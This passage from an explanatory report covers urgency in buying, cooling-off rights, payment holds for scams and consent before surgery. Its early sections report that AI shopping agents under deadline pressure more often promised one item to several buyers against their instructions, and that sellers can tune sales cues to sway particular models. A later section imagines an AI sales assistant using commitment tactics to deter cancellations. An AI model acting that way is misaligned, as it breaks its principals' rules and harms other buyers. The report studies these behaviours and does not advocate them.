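When an AI agent makes the choice, a seller's claim of urgency has to influence the agent instead of a person. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the influence of such claims by the extra price a model will accept. The researchers showed AI models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

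Adding "Only a few left in stock" to a product's description offset a price increase of at most 2% for any of the six models the researchers compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the scarce product 95% of the time when prices were equal, but a 1.6% higher price cancelled the preference. A neutral sentence offset a 2% increase, so the model may have preferred the longer description. Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product only 19% of the time at equal prices, so the scarcity sentence made it less likely to choose that product.

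The models did respond to other kinds of sales talk. For GPT-4o, describing a product as a bestseller chosen by more than 10,000 customers was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 item, and an expert recommendation about 20%. Sellers trying to influence AI shoppers might therefore do better with claims about popularity than with countdowns.

The researchers tested one scarcity sentence and no deadlines. Their models had to choose one of two products immediately, so they could not wait or look elsewhere. An expiring offer does much of its harm by stopping a buyer from searching, which this experiment could not detect.

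### Agents working to a deadline

A user can also put an agent under pressure by giving it a deadline. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 AI agents bought and sold goods. Each of five models ran 20 of the agents for a simulated week, once with ordinary instructions and once with added pressure. The pressured agents had to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, pay a $400 bill, and keep to a stricter spending limit on each item.

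Under deadline pressure, the agents agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 without deadlines. They also tried to promise a single item to several buyers 107 times, up from 71, although they had been instructed not to break the rules. All five models did this more often with deadlines.

The share of the agents' completed purchases linked to seller misconduct rose from 14% to 19%, but the evidence for this increase is weaker than for the rise in deals. The increase fell just short of statistical significance after Wang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06), and the share did not rise in one of the three simulated markets.

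In 161 of the 170 purchases that make up the 19%, the seller had promised the same item to someone else. Wang and colleagues had excluded sales in which an inspection would have revealed a missing or misdescribed item, and only two of the remaining 879 purchases had such a problem. In most of the 170 cases, the agent's user would have received the item and another buyer would have been let down. This means that fewer than one in five users lost out, and that one user's deadline can harm another buyer.

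The pressured agents did not overspend to meet their targets. About 95% of their purchases were within the stricter price limit, compared with 71% of purchases by agents not given that limit. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the deadlines, because an agent told to make at least two purchases might buy more even without a deadline.

### Whether delegation protects the buyer

Delegating to an agent can protect a buyer from some kinds of urgency. The agent does not get tired and can search quickly, and the buyer may never see the countdown. In the earlier example of two clinics, an offer worth 60 to the woman expired if she left to enquire elsewhere, so she accepted it. If an agent could get the second clinic's offer before the first expired, at almost no cost, she could take the better of the two, which would be worth 68 on average. This works for prices and appointment dates, but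 an agent cannot speed up a physical examination or decide for her how much risk to her eyesight she would accept.

Delegation can also create new weaknesses. If millions of buyers use the same model, a seller who finds a sentence that influences it can use that sentence on all of them. The differences between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet suggest that sellers would have to adapt their tactics to each model, and that testing one model does not show that another is safe. If the agent must ask its user to approve each purchase, the user can end up like the surgeon, approving recommendations faster than anyone can check them.

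A false deadline can also reach the agent through its user. Suppose the woman believes the clinic's claim that the price ends at midnight and tells her agent to book before then. The agent may treat midnight as her own requirement. If she had instead asked it to find out whether the price changes at midnight, it could have checked before booking.

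## The argument for compulsory delay

The argument for making people wait before an irreversible decision has four premises: people under pressure make more mistakes, some of those mistakes cannot be undone, time reveals some of them before it is too late, and those who profit from haste will not allow that time voluntarily. The conclusion is that the law should require a delay. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because waiting has drawbacks that the premises leave out.

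### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Experiments support the claim that hurried people make more mistakes, at least over seconds and minutes. But people who sign in a hurry may have taken their time deciding. A woman who has been reading about laser eye surgery for two years may book on the last night of a sale because it is cheaper, and another week would teach her nothing. Her case shows that pressure does not always cause a mistake, but the argument for delay requires only that it make mistakes more common across everyone who faces the same deadline.

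Waiting can be irreversible too. A patient who puts off an urgent operation may lose part of the bowel, and a family that thinks for a week about a house may lose it to another buyer. So the premise about irreversibility supports delay only where waiting keeps more options open than acting does.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why keeping options open has value even to a person who doesn't mind risk. The OECD credits the economist Henry with the same idea in the same year. Their reasoning applies to wilderness that someone wants to develop. Developers who wait can still build later, but once they build, nobody can restore the land if it turns out to have been worth more untouched.

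Suppose, with invented numbers, that development has a 60% chance of a net gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a net loss of 10. Building now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn would build. If a year of research would reveal which outcome to expect, the planner could wait and build only if it would bring a gain, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, and waiting makes sense if the loss from delay is smaller than that.

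### What time can reveal

A patient who waits can learn new facts, for example from a second opinion, and can also find that she feels differently. Behavioural economists call a strong passing feeling such as hunger, fear or excitement a "hot" state, and its absence a "cold" one.

People in a hot state tend to know that the feeling will fade but underestimate how much, according to *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000). The paper cites an experiment in which office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who knew the snack would arrive just after lunch, when they would be full, 56% of those who were hungry while choosing picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Inexperience can't explain the difference, because everyone has felt hunger come and go many times.

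Unlike someone choosing a snack, a person choosing surgery may not be mainly concerned with how she will feel later. Rizzo and Whitman (2009) point out in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* that parents give up pleasures to send their children to college. If the woman wants laser surgery because a job requires good eyesight without glasses, the operation might not be a mistake even if her excitement is gone by Thursday.

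A more practical objection is that people may not use the time. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports that people did not change their minds when researchers at Deakin University in Australia gave them a cooling-off period. This is a serious problem for a right of withdrawal, which requires the buyer to act. It matters less for a waiting period, when a second opinion can arrive or a feeling can fade without the person having to cancel anything. Even so, time alone may not reveal many mistakes.

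### Why sellers may not offer time

Some sellers give customers time to reconsider because it can be profitable. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013) models sellers who advise customers on whether a product suits them. Wary customers discount that advice, but they have more reason to believe a seller who will take the product back on generous terms. So a clinic with wary patients could gain by letting them cancel.

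Businesses can also restrain their AI systems. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of an AI sales agent, counts revenue gained by pressure as a failure. Its triggers for pausing the agent on a website included complaints at more than three times the previous rate and unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of a week's conversations.

These examples show that the premise is false for some sellers, but those sellers do not help the buyers who most need time. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, sellers give credulous customers unfavourable terms because those customers believe the sales talk anyway. A company can also drop its own rules when sales fall. Even sellers who would prefer a calmer market may keep pressing customers because their rivals do, and a law that binds every seller could let them stop.

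A law can still make things worse. Inderst and Hoffmann, in *Regulating Cancellation Rights with Consumer Experimentation*, find that unregulated contracts lead to too few cancellations because firms ignore the effect on other firms in the market. Yet in their model, a compulsory minimum cancellation period is efficient only if firms capture much of the value the market creates, and it backfires otherwise.

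### When delay pays

Whether the law should impose a delay therefore depends on how its benefits compare with its costs. Let m be the chance that the choice is a mistake, d the chance that delay reveals the mistake in time, L the loss if it goes ahead, and C the average cost of waiting for everyone affected. Delay pays when

m × d × L > C

In the wilderness example, m is 0.4, d is 1 and L is 10, so the left side is the same 4 as before.

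All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | m | d | L | m × d × L | C | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser eye surgery at a clinic that presses patients, one-week wait | 5% | 20% | £20,000 | £200 | £70 | Yes |
| Urgent bowel operation, one-day wait | 5% | 20% | £50,000 | £500 | £5,000 | No |

The bowel operation fails the test although the possible loss is larger and mistakes are just as common. A day's wait brings a 10% chance of further damage that would cost £50,000, as much as a mistaken operation, so C is £5,000. A law that exempted emergencies would avoid that cost, but only if clinics could not describe ordinary sales as emergencies.

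C has to include the patient's impatience, the clinic's empty appointments, the inconvenience to a relative who rearranges a day off, and the harm to people who lose their nerve and miss an operation that would have been good for them. Anyone who counted every cancellation as a mistake avoided would see a rule that deterred many people from beneficial operations as a success.

Lawmakers will rarely know m, but they can work out how large it must be for a delay to be worthwhile. With the other numbers for laser surgery, a week's wait is worthwhile if more than 1.75% of bookings are mistakes, since £70 is 1.75% of 20% of £20,000. They can then ask whether a rate above that is plausible.

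The inequality also helps to set the length of a wait, because later days usually reveal fewer mistakes than earlier ones. Suppose three days would reveal 15% of the mistakes at the eye clinic, a week 20%, and four weeks 22%. Each percentage point is worth £10 per patient (5% × 1% × £20,000), and each day costs £10. The first three days are worth £150 and cost £30. The next four are worth £50 and cost £40, so they are just worthwhile. The last three weeks are worth £20 and cost £210. A four-week wait would fail the test, because it would be worth £220 in total and cost £280. A week is the best of the three lengths.

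### How a wait changes what sellers do

Manipulation raises m, the rate of mistakes. If the eye clinic's patients made mistakes in only 1% of bookings when nobody pressed them, a week's wait would be worth £40 per patient, less than its £70 cost. The false deadline raises the rate to 5%, which makes the wait worth more than it costs.

A compulsory wait can also remove the seller's reason to apply pressure. Loewenstein and colleagues model a car dealer whose "sales hype" temporarily excites customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hype adds £100 to a buyer's enjoyment of the car in the first month and half as much each month after that. The excitement is then worth about £200 over a year. A buyer who expected it to last all year at full strength would value it at £1,200. A buyer whose guess fell halfway between those figures would value it at £700, and might overpay by £500. After a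 month's wait, the excitement has fallen to £50 a month, and the same error might lead the buyer to overpay by only £250.

In the model, a dealer who knows about this bias uses more hype and charges a higher price. When customers can cancel for a full refund at the end of a compulsory wait, hype is less profitable, so the dealer uses less of it and lowers the price. Loewenstein and colleagues do not show that the wait is beneficial overall, but they expect it to help most where excitement fades quickly and buyers lose little by briefly going without the product.

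A compulsory delay's deterrent effect is easy to miss when judging the rule. Suppose the wait makes a clinic stop pressing patients, so that mistakes fall from 5% of bookings to 1%, and patients then discover a fifth of the remaining mistakes while waiting. The average loss per patient drops from £1,000 to £160, a saving of £840. Someone who counted only the discovered mistakes would put the benefit at £40 and might repeal the rule.

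A right of withdrawal gives sellers less reason to stop pressuring buyers, because anyone who signs and then does nothing is still bound. Some salespeople even use the right to persuade people to sign, as Harrison told The New Daily in *'Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us'* (2016).

Sellers may also change their prices. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) compares a right to return a product with a rule that buyers must confirm their purchase after a wait. An invented example shows the kind of loss that confirmation can help prevent. A product costs nothing to make and is worth £100 to people who are in the mood for it when it arrives and £20 to everyone else. On any day, 60% of people are in the mood, so it is worth £68 on average. People who are in the mood when they order would pay £84, and the others would pay £44. The seller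 earns more by charging £84 than £44, and buyers then lose an average of £16 each.

If buyers must confirm on a later day, only 36% will be in the mood to buy both times. The seller now earns more by charging £44 and selling to everyone, which leaves buyers £24 better off on average. But if the seller had already been charging £44, the rule would only have delayed the purchase. With a right of return, nobody keeps a product they regret, but the seller can charge those who keep it its full value to them. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither rule is always better than the other, and that neither always helps consumers.

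### Whether delay is paternalistic

Of 1,000 patients at the clinic that pressures patients, 50 would be making a mistake, and the wait would reveal 10 of those mistakes. The other 990 patients would gain nothing from waiting. They can fairly ask why a paternalistic law, one that restricts people's freedom for their own good, should apply to them.

The economist Colin Camerer and four colleagues, including Loewenstein, defended some rules of this kind in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They called a rule "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who make errors and does little or no harm to others. A cooling-off period can fit that description, since a person who has thought carefully can still do what she wants a few days later.

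Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, disagrees that waiting periods are asymmetric, because everyone has to wait, however carefully they have already thought. He does regard them as "soft" paternalism, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term for preventing choices that are not fully voluntary, such as ill-informed ones. Feinberg called overriding voluntary choices "hard" paternalism. The disagreement about asymmetry is partly about what counts as a small burden, since most people can easily spend another week in glasses but not another week in pain.

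Under Feinberg's distinction, the case for delay is stronger when someone has created false urgency. A patient who books because of a false deadline has not made a fully informed choice, and a delay protects her from the clinic as much as from herself. Delaying a competent patient whom nobody has pressed or misled is harder to defend.

Rule-makers may impose waiting periods on top of bans and limits, although supporters sometimes present them as a mild alternative. Grossmann asked members of the American public to set rules for a gamble in which a player could open up to 25 boxes. Each held $20, but one randomly chosen box wiped out the winnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and some could also make the player wait a day before choosing. Those who imposed the wait did not relax the cap. They expected the wait to make the average player more cautious, but apparently still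 wanted the cap to restrain extreme risk-takers. The study tested only one gamble, and only four of the rule-makers' decisions applied to real players.

Rizzo and Whitman ask why the later, calmer self should outrank the earlier one. A person may feel guilty after indulging, but guilt is also a hot state, and it passes too. They cite research by Kivetz and Keinan in which people looking back over longer periods regretted missed pleasures more than indulgences. The person in the moment may also be better informed, like a dieter who learns how good the tiramisu looks only when it arrives.

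One reply is that a waiting period requires the person to want the operation both before and after the wait, so the calm self does not decide alone. This still favours inaction, because a refusal at either time stops the operation. That bias is reasonable when acting is irreversible and waiting is not. It is less reasonable for a patient who calmly chose a beneficial operation and then panics the night before, because a longer wait gives the patient more chances to panic and withdraw.

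### A wait chosen in advance

Many people already make themselves wait. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the rule of never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to drink away his wages and so takes a route home that avoids the bar. They treat such choices as better evidence of what a person wants than a lawmaker's guess.

Suppose a bank lets customers choose a 24-hour hold on their own large transfers. The hold applies only to customers who choose it, so it doesn't override any competent person who hasn't agreed to it. The bank also doesn't have to decide whether a customer's calm judgment should outrank her excited judgment, because she decided that herself when she chose the hold. If a caller tells her she must pay tonight, she can truthfully say that she can't.

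The hold must be slow to remove, or the caller will tell her to switch it off. If removal also takes 24 hours, pressuring her in the moment achieves nothing. But she may then face a real emergency that she did not foresee when she chose the hold, and her earlier decision will block a later one based on better information. She could reduce that risk by naming a relative who can release the money early.

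Voluntary waits also miss people who underestimate how strongly excitement or fear will affect them, because they have little reason to sign up. A law could narrow that gap by making banks and clinics ask every customer, at a calm moment, whether she wants a wait, and by forbidding them to waive it under pressure. Businesses would have to honour the delay, but only for customers who had chosen it.

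## Cancelling a purchase and holding a payment

Lawmakers have been giving buyers time to change their minds since the 1960s, so there is a long record of whether buyers use it. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the idea to a 1964 British law on hire purchase, which American states soon adapted for door-to-door sales. Buyers at home couldn't walk away from a salesman as they could in a shop, and some signed just to get him to leave. Supporters expected the laws to make high-pressure selling pointless, because buyers could cancel after the salesman had gone.

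A right to cancel helps only if the seller can be made to return the money. Someone who is paying a fraudster needs their bank to stop the payment before it leaves the account, which is the purpose of a payment hold.

### The American, European and Australian rules

| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, or $130 or more at temporary places such as fairs | Distance sales, such as online orders, and sales away from the trader's premises | Sales of more than A$100 that begin with an uninvited call or visit |
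| Time to cancel | Three business days | 14 days, from delivery for goods and from the agreement for services | Ten business days |
| Main exceptions | Sales made entirely online, by phone or by post; property, insurance and securities; emergencies in which the buyer waives the right | Healthcare; perishable or custom-made goods; sealed hygiene products once opened; hotel bookings for set dates | Sales that the buyer starts, such as a visit to a shop |

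The American rule, set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), treats it as unfair and deceptive for a door-to-door seller not to tell buyers about their right to cancel. The seller must tell them both orally and in writing, and must refund them within ten business days of a valid cancellation (FTC, 1995). A separate federal law gives many people who borrow against their home three days to cancel, though not those borrowing to buy it.

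The European right also exists because online shoppers can't inspect goods before they buy. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* (Santos Silva and García-Micó, 2024) explains that the trader must refund a buyer within 14 days of hearing that they have withdrawn, while the buyer normally pays the return postage. If the trader never mentions the right, the buyer gets up to 12 more months to use it. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online traders to provide an online withdrawal function, such as a button. A customer loses the right once the trader has finished a service, if they asked for it to start immediately and acknowledged that they would then lose the right.

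In Australia, the seller generally can't take payment during the ten business days, much as Mankowski recommended for doorstep sales.

None of these rules would help the woman who asked a clinic's website about laser eye surgery. The American rule leaves out online sales, the European one leaves out healthcare, and the Australian one would not apply because she approached the clinic.

### How often buyers cancel

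In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, nearly all of them home improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% of buyers did.

Sellers who told customers about the right to cancel, as well as giving written notice, reported more cancellations. Among those who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. The difference was statistically significant, but the sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One seller said he didn't mention it because doing so might prompt a cancellation.

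These are percentages of sellers, not of customers. If 2% of all buyers cancel, a contractor with 20 customers has a two-in-three chance of seeing no cancellations, while one with 200 customers will almost certainly see at least one. Some of the sellers who answered "never" may simply have had few customers. Even among the sellers who mentioned the right to cancel, only 14% said at least one buyer in twenty cancelled.

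Older American research also found that consumers rarely used cancellation rights. In a 1981 survey of 112 executives at direct-selling companies, those who gave an estimate said that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days, on average. A survey of more than 1,400 consumers that year found nobody who had used the federal rule, although hundreds had bought something it covered.

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates, from a telephone survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state, that about 8% of consumers had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This looks higher than the earlier figures, but it counts people instead of contracts. If the average person had made four purchases with such a right, 8% of people would amount to roughly 2% of purchases.

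Buyers in Victoria who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the cancellation period ended. Some people seem to regret a purchase at once, while others seem to act only when the deadline is near. A reminder a day or two before the deadline might therefore help buyers who would otherwise miss it.

The Victorian study also found that buyers rarely used the right for building work or places in retirement villages. Those contracts take a long time to negotiate, and people with doubts usually drop out before signing, so low use doesn't mean buyers lacked time. Home buyers in Victoria had three business days to cancel unless they had bought at auction, where a bidder may have only seconds to decide.

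### Satisfied buyers, deterred sellers or inertia

Satisfaction explains some of the low use of cancellation rights. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% of buyers said they were very satisfied, and only seven people were unhappy before their goods arrived. But 82% of buyers received their goods after the three-day cancellation period had ended, so most could not find out in time whether the product was poor. The European rule avoids this problem for goods by starting the cancellation period at delivery.

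Telling buyers about the right is not enough, since about 80% of those in that survey said they had heard of it before agreeing to the purchase. Of the dissatisfied customers who explained why they had done nothing, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. Fewer than 30 people answered, so these figures are rough.

Recent Australian buyers were less content. In July 2026 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, published a review of uninvited selling. According to the ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, about 40% of people who had bought this way in the past two years regretted it. Only 63% said the salesperson had told them about the cooling-off period. Some buyers must have regretted the purchase only after it was too late to cancel, for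 instance when a solar battery failed months later, so the 40% does not measure how many people should have cancelled.

Another possibility is that the right to cancel discourages bad sellers, which would leave buyers with little to cancel. Officials in several American states reported in the early 1970s that complaints had fallen sharply after their laws took effect. Sovern doubts that such rare cancellations could deter an unscrupulous seller, and simple arithmetic supports him. A salesman who presses ten reluctant people into signing and loses two to cancellation still has eight sales he would not otherwise have made. He has a reason to stop only if he loses much more from each cancellation than the time he spent on the sale.

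A fair test of deterrence would compare similar places with and without the right to cancel. The 1981 consumer survey attempted this for telephone sales, where only some states gave buyers that right. In states with a law, 77% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70% elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in states without the law were slightly more likely to believe that they could cancel, so the comparison can't show whether the law made sellers behave better.

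The Deakin University research mentioned earlier offers evidence for inertia. In an online survey by Harrison and his colleague Josh Newton, 759 people made a choice and could later switch to a different option. According to Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), nobody who had to get in touch to switch did so. When the researchers contacted people and asked them to choose again, 30% switched.

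If the groups were otherwise alike, about three in ten of those who stayed silent were keeping an option they liked less. But the question itself may have prompted some people to switch, and an online survey involves much lower stakes than buying a solar system on credit. The result shows that silence is poor evidence of satisfaction, but the survey didn't measure how many real buyers stay bound to purchases they regret.

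### Sellers who plan for the cooling-off period

Sellers can adapt to a right of withdrawal. In *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012), the legal scholar Sven Hoeppner argues that the right gives sellers a reason to create a commitment strong enough to outlast the withdrawal period. If a buyer has two weeks to withdraw, the seller needs more than a signature, because the buyer must still feel committed on the fourteenth day.

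Hoeppner describes techniques that suit this purpose. A salesperson might ask for something large, accept the refusal, and then ask for something smaller, which the buyer feels obliged to accept in return for the concession. Another relies on people's wish to appear consistent. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that some sales organisations had customers fill out the sales agreement themselves, specifically because of cooling-off laws. People find it harder to go back on an order they have written out by hand.

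The effort of cancelling then adds to this feeling of commitment. Hoeppner uses psychology and economic theory to predict that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will cancel them. The low cancellation rates fit this prediction.

An AI sales assistant could use the same techniques at very little cost. It could ask the woman at the eye clinic to type out why she wants to stop wearing glasses, then quote her answer back to her the day before her right to cancel ends. The message might contain no deadline and nothing false, and a regulator that checked only the original sales conversation would miss it.

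Few people use the right to cancel, but companies can also cite it in their defence to make a bad contract look fair. First Alliance, an American lender that Sovern calls predatory, answered criticism of one loan by pointing out that the borrower had two separate three-day periods to reject it.

### Making buyers confirm

Under opt-in confirmation, a sale lapses rather than standing if the buyer does nothing. Hoeppner proposes this under the name "presumed withdrawal", but the idea is much older. A model law drafted by America's National Consumer Law Center in 1970 would have freed buyers from any sale made away from the seller's premises unless they later affirmed it in writing. In Harrison's version, the contract would lapse unless the buyer contacted the seller between 24 and 48 hours after signing, and the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime.

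In the Deakin survey, a small test of this idea, one group had to get in touch to opt in, and nobody did. If people were as passive under a real opt-in rule, they would lose the purchases they wanted along with the ones they regretted.

For example, suppose 100 people sign a contract and, after thinking it over, 70 would want to keep it and 30 would not.

| Rule | Bound but unwilling | Willing but left without a contract |
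|---|---|---|
| Right of withdrawal, and nobody acts | 30 | 0 |
| Opt-in confirmation, and nobody acts | 0 | 70 |
| Someone neutral asks everyone to choose | 0 | 0 |

The opt-in rule produces more errors in this example, but they are easier to correct. Someone whose contract lapses by mistake can usually sign another, while someone bound by mistake may have no way out. The case for opt-in confirmation is therefore stronger for a large loan than for a vacuum cleaner. In both cases, asking the buyer a neutral question works better than relying on silence. Harrison has good reason to keep the seller from asking, since a seller would use the call to sell again, so someone else has to ask, such as the company that processes the payment.

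The ACCC now recommends replacing the Australian cooling-off period with opt-in confirmation. Buyers would have to confirm the purchase within a set period, separately from the sales conversation, before the sale took effect or anyone could process a payment. The regulator also wants higher penalties and a review within two years of the change.

The Consumer Action Law Centre commissioned the Deakin research and promoted its findings on opt-in, but now thinks the new model does not go far enough. In the centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short*, chief executive Stephanie Tonkin objects that the model relies on salespeople who already break the law, and calls for a ban on uninvited selling. Energy Consumers Australia, in its *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026), also regrets that the regulator stopped short of a ban.

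Tonkin's objection is partly right, because a dishonest seller could forge a confirmation or coach the buyer on what to say. But opt-in confirmation gives sellers a reason to disclose the rule, since they lose the sale if the buyer doesn't know to confirm. With a right of withdrawal, a seller who doesn't mention it keeps customers who would have used it. The ACCC says its approach would also preserve uninvited selling for the minority of consumers who value it.

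Buyers may resent a compulsory interval. A 1974 American law known as RESPA required lenders to give home buyers certain information at least 12 days before they completed the purchase. Some purchases took much longer, perhaps because lenders were trying to discredit the law. Angry buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law, and by 2013 the required interval was one business day.

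### The cost of generous returns

In Sovern's survey, 83% of the traditional sellers who answered the question said cooling-off rights had cost them nothing or very little. Sovern said in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that when a buyer doesn't cancel, the seller's only expense is some paper.

Online shops have higher costs because their customers return more purchases. Santos Silva and García-Micó describe people who order several sizes and keep one, or who wear an outfit to a party and send it back. Shipping and processing returns can cost so much that large retailers such as Amazon sometimes let customers keep an item they wanted to return. Shops recover these costs through their prices, so customers who never return anything pay too, and the extra packaging and transport harm the environment.

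Santos Silva and García-Micó would keep the right of withdrawal but add opt-in confirmation for people who return far more than average. These customers would have to wait and then confirm each order before it became binding, while the shop held the item and price. The wait would be longer for customers who had returned more. The proposal would exclude urgent products such as medicines and food.

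Shortening the cancellation period for everyone might not reduce returns. Santos Silva and García-Micó cite studies in which people were more likely to return things when they had less time, apparently because people with more time put it off. A longer period can therefore lead to fewer cancellations, unless someone reminds buyers that it is running out.

Easy returns can also make hurried buying seem safe. A shopper may think less carefully when she sees a countdown because she expects to return the item if it disappoints her. That is a reasonable way to buy a coat if she does return it, but a poor habit to carry over to a decision that nobody can reverse.

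### Holding a suspicious payment

Many scams depend on urgency. A caller posing as a member of a bank's fraud department might tell a customer that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" account at once. She authorises the transfer herself, and the money may be gone within minutes.

| Rule | Who can intervene | When | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 | The customer's bank | It has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer | The end of the fourth business day after it receives the order |
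| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 | The police, by an order to banks | They reasonably believe that the customer will pay a scammer | 30 days, which they can extend up to five times |
| Singapore banks' practice from October 2025 | Major retail banks | Transfers within a day would take more than half of an account holding at least S$50,000 | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the transfer |
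| Rule 2165 of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, as amended in 2022 | The customer's broker | It reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment prevents self-protection | 55 business days, in stages |

Before the British regulations took effect in October 2024, banks generally had to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. That could leave staff too little time to reach a customer and find out what was happening. A bank that uses the longer period the regulations allow must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and how to resolve it. The bank must also find grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, so it can't hold a payment simply because it is large.

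A scammer can try to defeat this kind of hold by coaching the victim. If the bank rings to ask about the transfer, she may say she is paying a builder, because the scammer has told her that bank staff are involved in the theft. The delay still gives her time to talk to someone else, but only if the scammer doesn't keep her on the phone throughout.

Singapore's law is meant for people who insist on paying after the police and their bank have warned them. The police can order banks to restrict such a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing, while allowing access to money for living expenses. This overrides the customer's decision, although a decision based on a scammer's lies is not fully voluntary in Feinberg's sense. The police can be mistaken about who has been deceived, and a customer who objects must appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

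Singapore's banks also impose a delay whether or not anyone suspects fraud. For 12 hours after someone sets up a new digital security token, the feature of a banking app that approves transactions, high-risk actions such as raising a transfer limit are unavailable. A thief who tricks a customer out of her login details therefore can't use a new phone to empty the account straight away. Scammers can't easily talk a bank out of fixed rules like this, but they can plan around them. Under the banks' rule on large transfers, for instance, a scammer could ask for 40% of the savings today and more tomorrow, though this would at least give the victim a night to reconsider.

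The American rule allows brokers to hold money but does not require it. A broker that does so must begin an internal review and, within two business days, notify everyone authorised to act on the account and any trusted contact the customer has named, except those it suspects of the exploitation. The basic hold lasts 15 business days. The broker can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to the authorities. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks, which may be long enough to investigate a relative who is draining an account but is a long time for a competent 70-year-old to wait for her own money.

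### Legitimate payments that get stuck

Most payments are legitimate, so even an accurate scam detector can hold more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, of which 200 are scams. Its system flags 150 of the scams and one in a thousand of the legitimate payments. The bank holds about 1,150 payments, of which about 1,000, or 87%, are legitimate.

Holding them can still be worthwhile. If the average scam would cost £5,000 and holding the payments exposes half of the scams among them, each hold saves about £326 on average. For most people, that outweighs a day or two of inconvenience. Delaying all million payments would save only 50p per payment, even if it exposed half of all the scams, so a bank would do better to select which payments to hold.

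Some delays cost customers much more than the average. A family whose deposit arrives two days late might lose the house they were buying. The British regulations make the bank liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer, but this would not compensate the family for losing the house. Banks could avoid some of this harm by letting customers verify a large payment before anyone is waiting for the money.

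Counting the payments a bank stops would overstate what holds achieve. Some victims would have recognised the scam without help, and others will pay the same scammer through another bank. To measure how much holds save, a bank would need to follow its customers after releasing or refusing their payments, and record how many still lost the money and how many missed a legitimate deadline.

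## Waiting periods before surgery and other medical procedures

Surgeons can't undo an operation the way banks can sometimes recover a payment, so medicine relies on checks beforehand, mainly the patient's consent. British law and professional guidance leave doctors to judge how long each patient needs before consenting. France, Australia and the United States have instead set fixed minimum waits for particular operations.

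### What valid consent requires

A patient's consent is valid only if she has the relevant information, has the capacity to use it, and makes the choice freely. Having too little time to decide can undermine all three conditions.

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading British ruling on what doctors must tell patients. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. For diabetic mothers, the risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during birth was 9 to 10%. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought a serious injury unlikely and expected that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulder stuck, and he went short of oxygen for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

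The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk doesn't alone determine whether it is material, because a small risk of blindness in one eye matters much more to someone who is already blind in the other.

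Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean at any of her fortnightly appointments, but once labour had gone wrong it was too late. Her situation resembles that of the patient who receives a document an hour before the deadline, except that she never received the information she needed.

The judges considered the objection that doctors lack the time for such discussions. They replied that the law had to impose the duty so that even doctors who are "more hurried" would be "obliged to pause". They added that doctors don't fulfil this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

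The ruling sets no minimum number of days. *Decision making and consent* (2020, updated December 2024), the guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, doesn't set one either. The GMC tells doctors to give patients time to consider information before and after deciding and, where relevant, to explain whether there is a time limit and what delay might mean. A surgeon with a real deadline should therefore disclose it, but must not press the patient to accept the advice.

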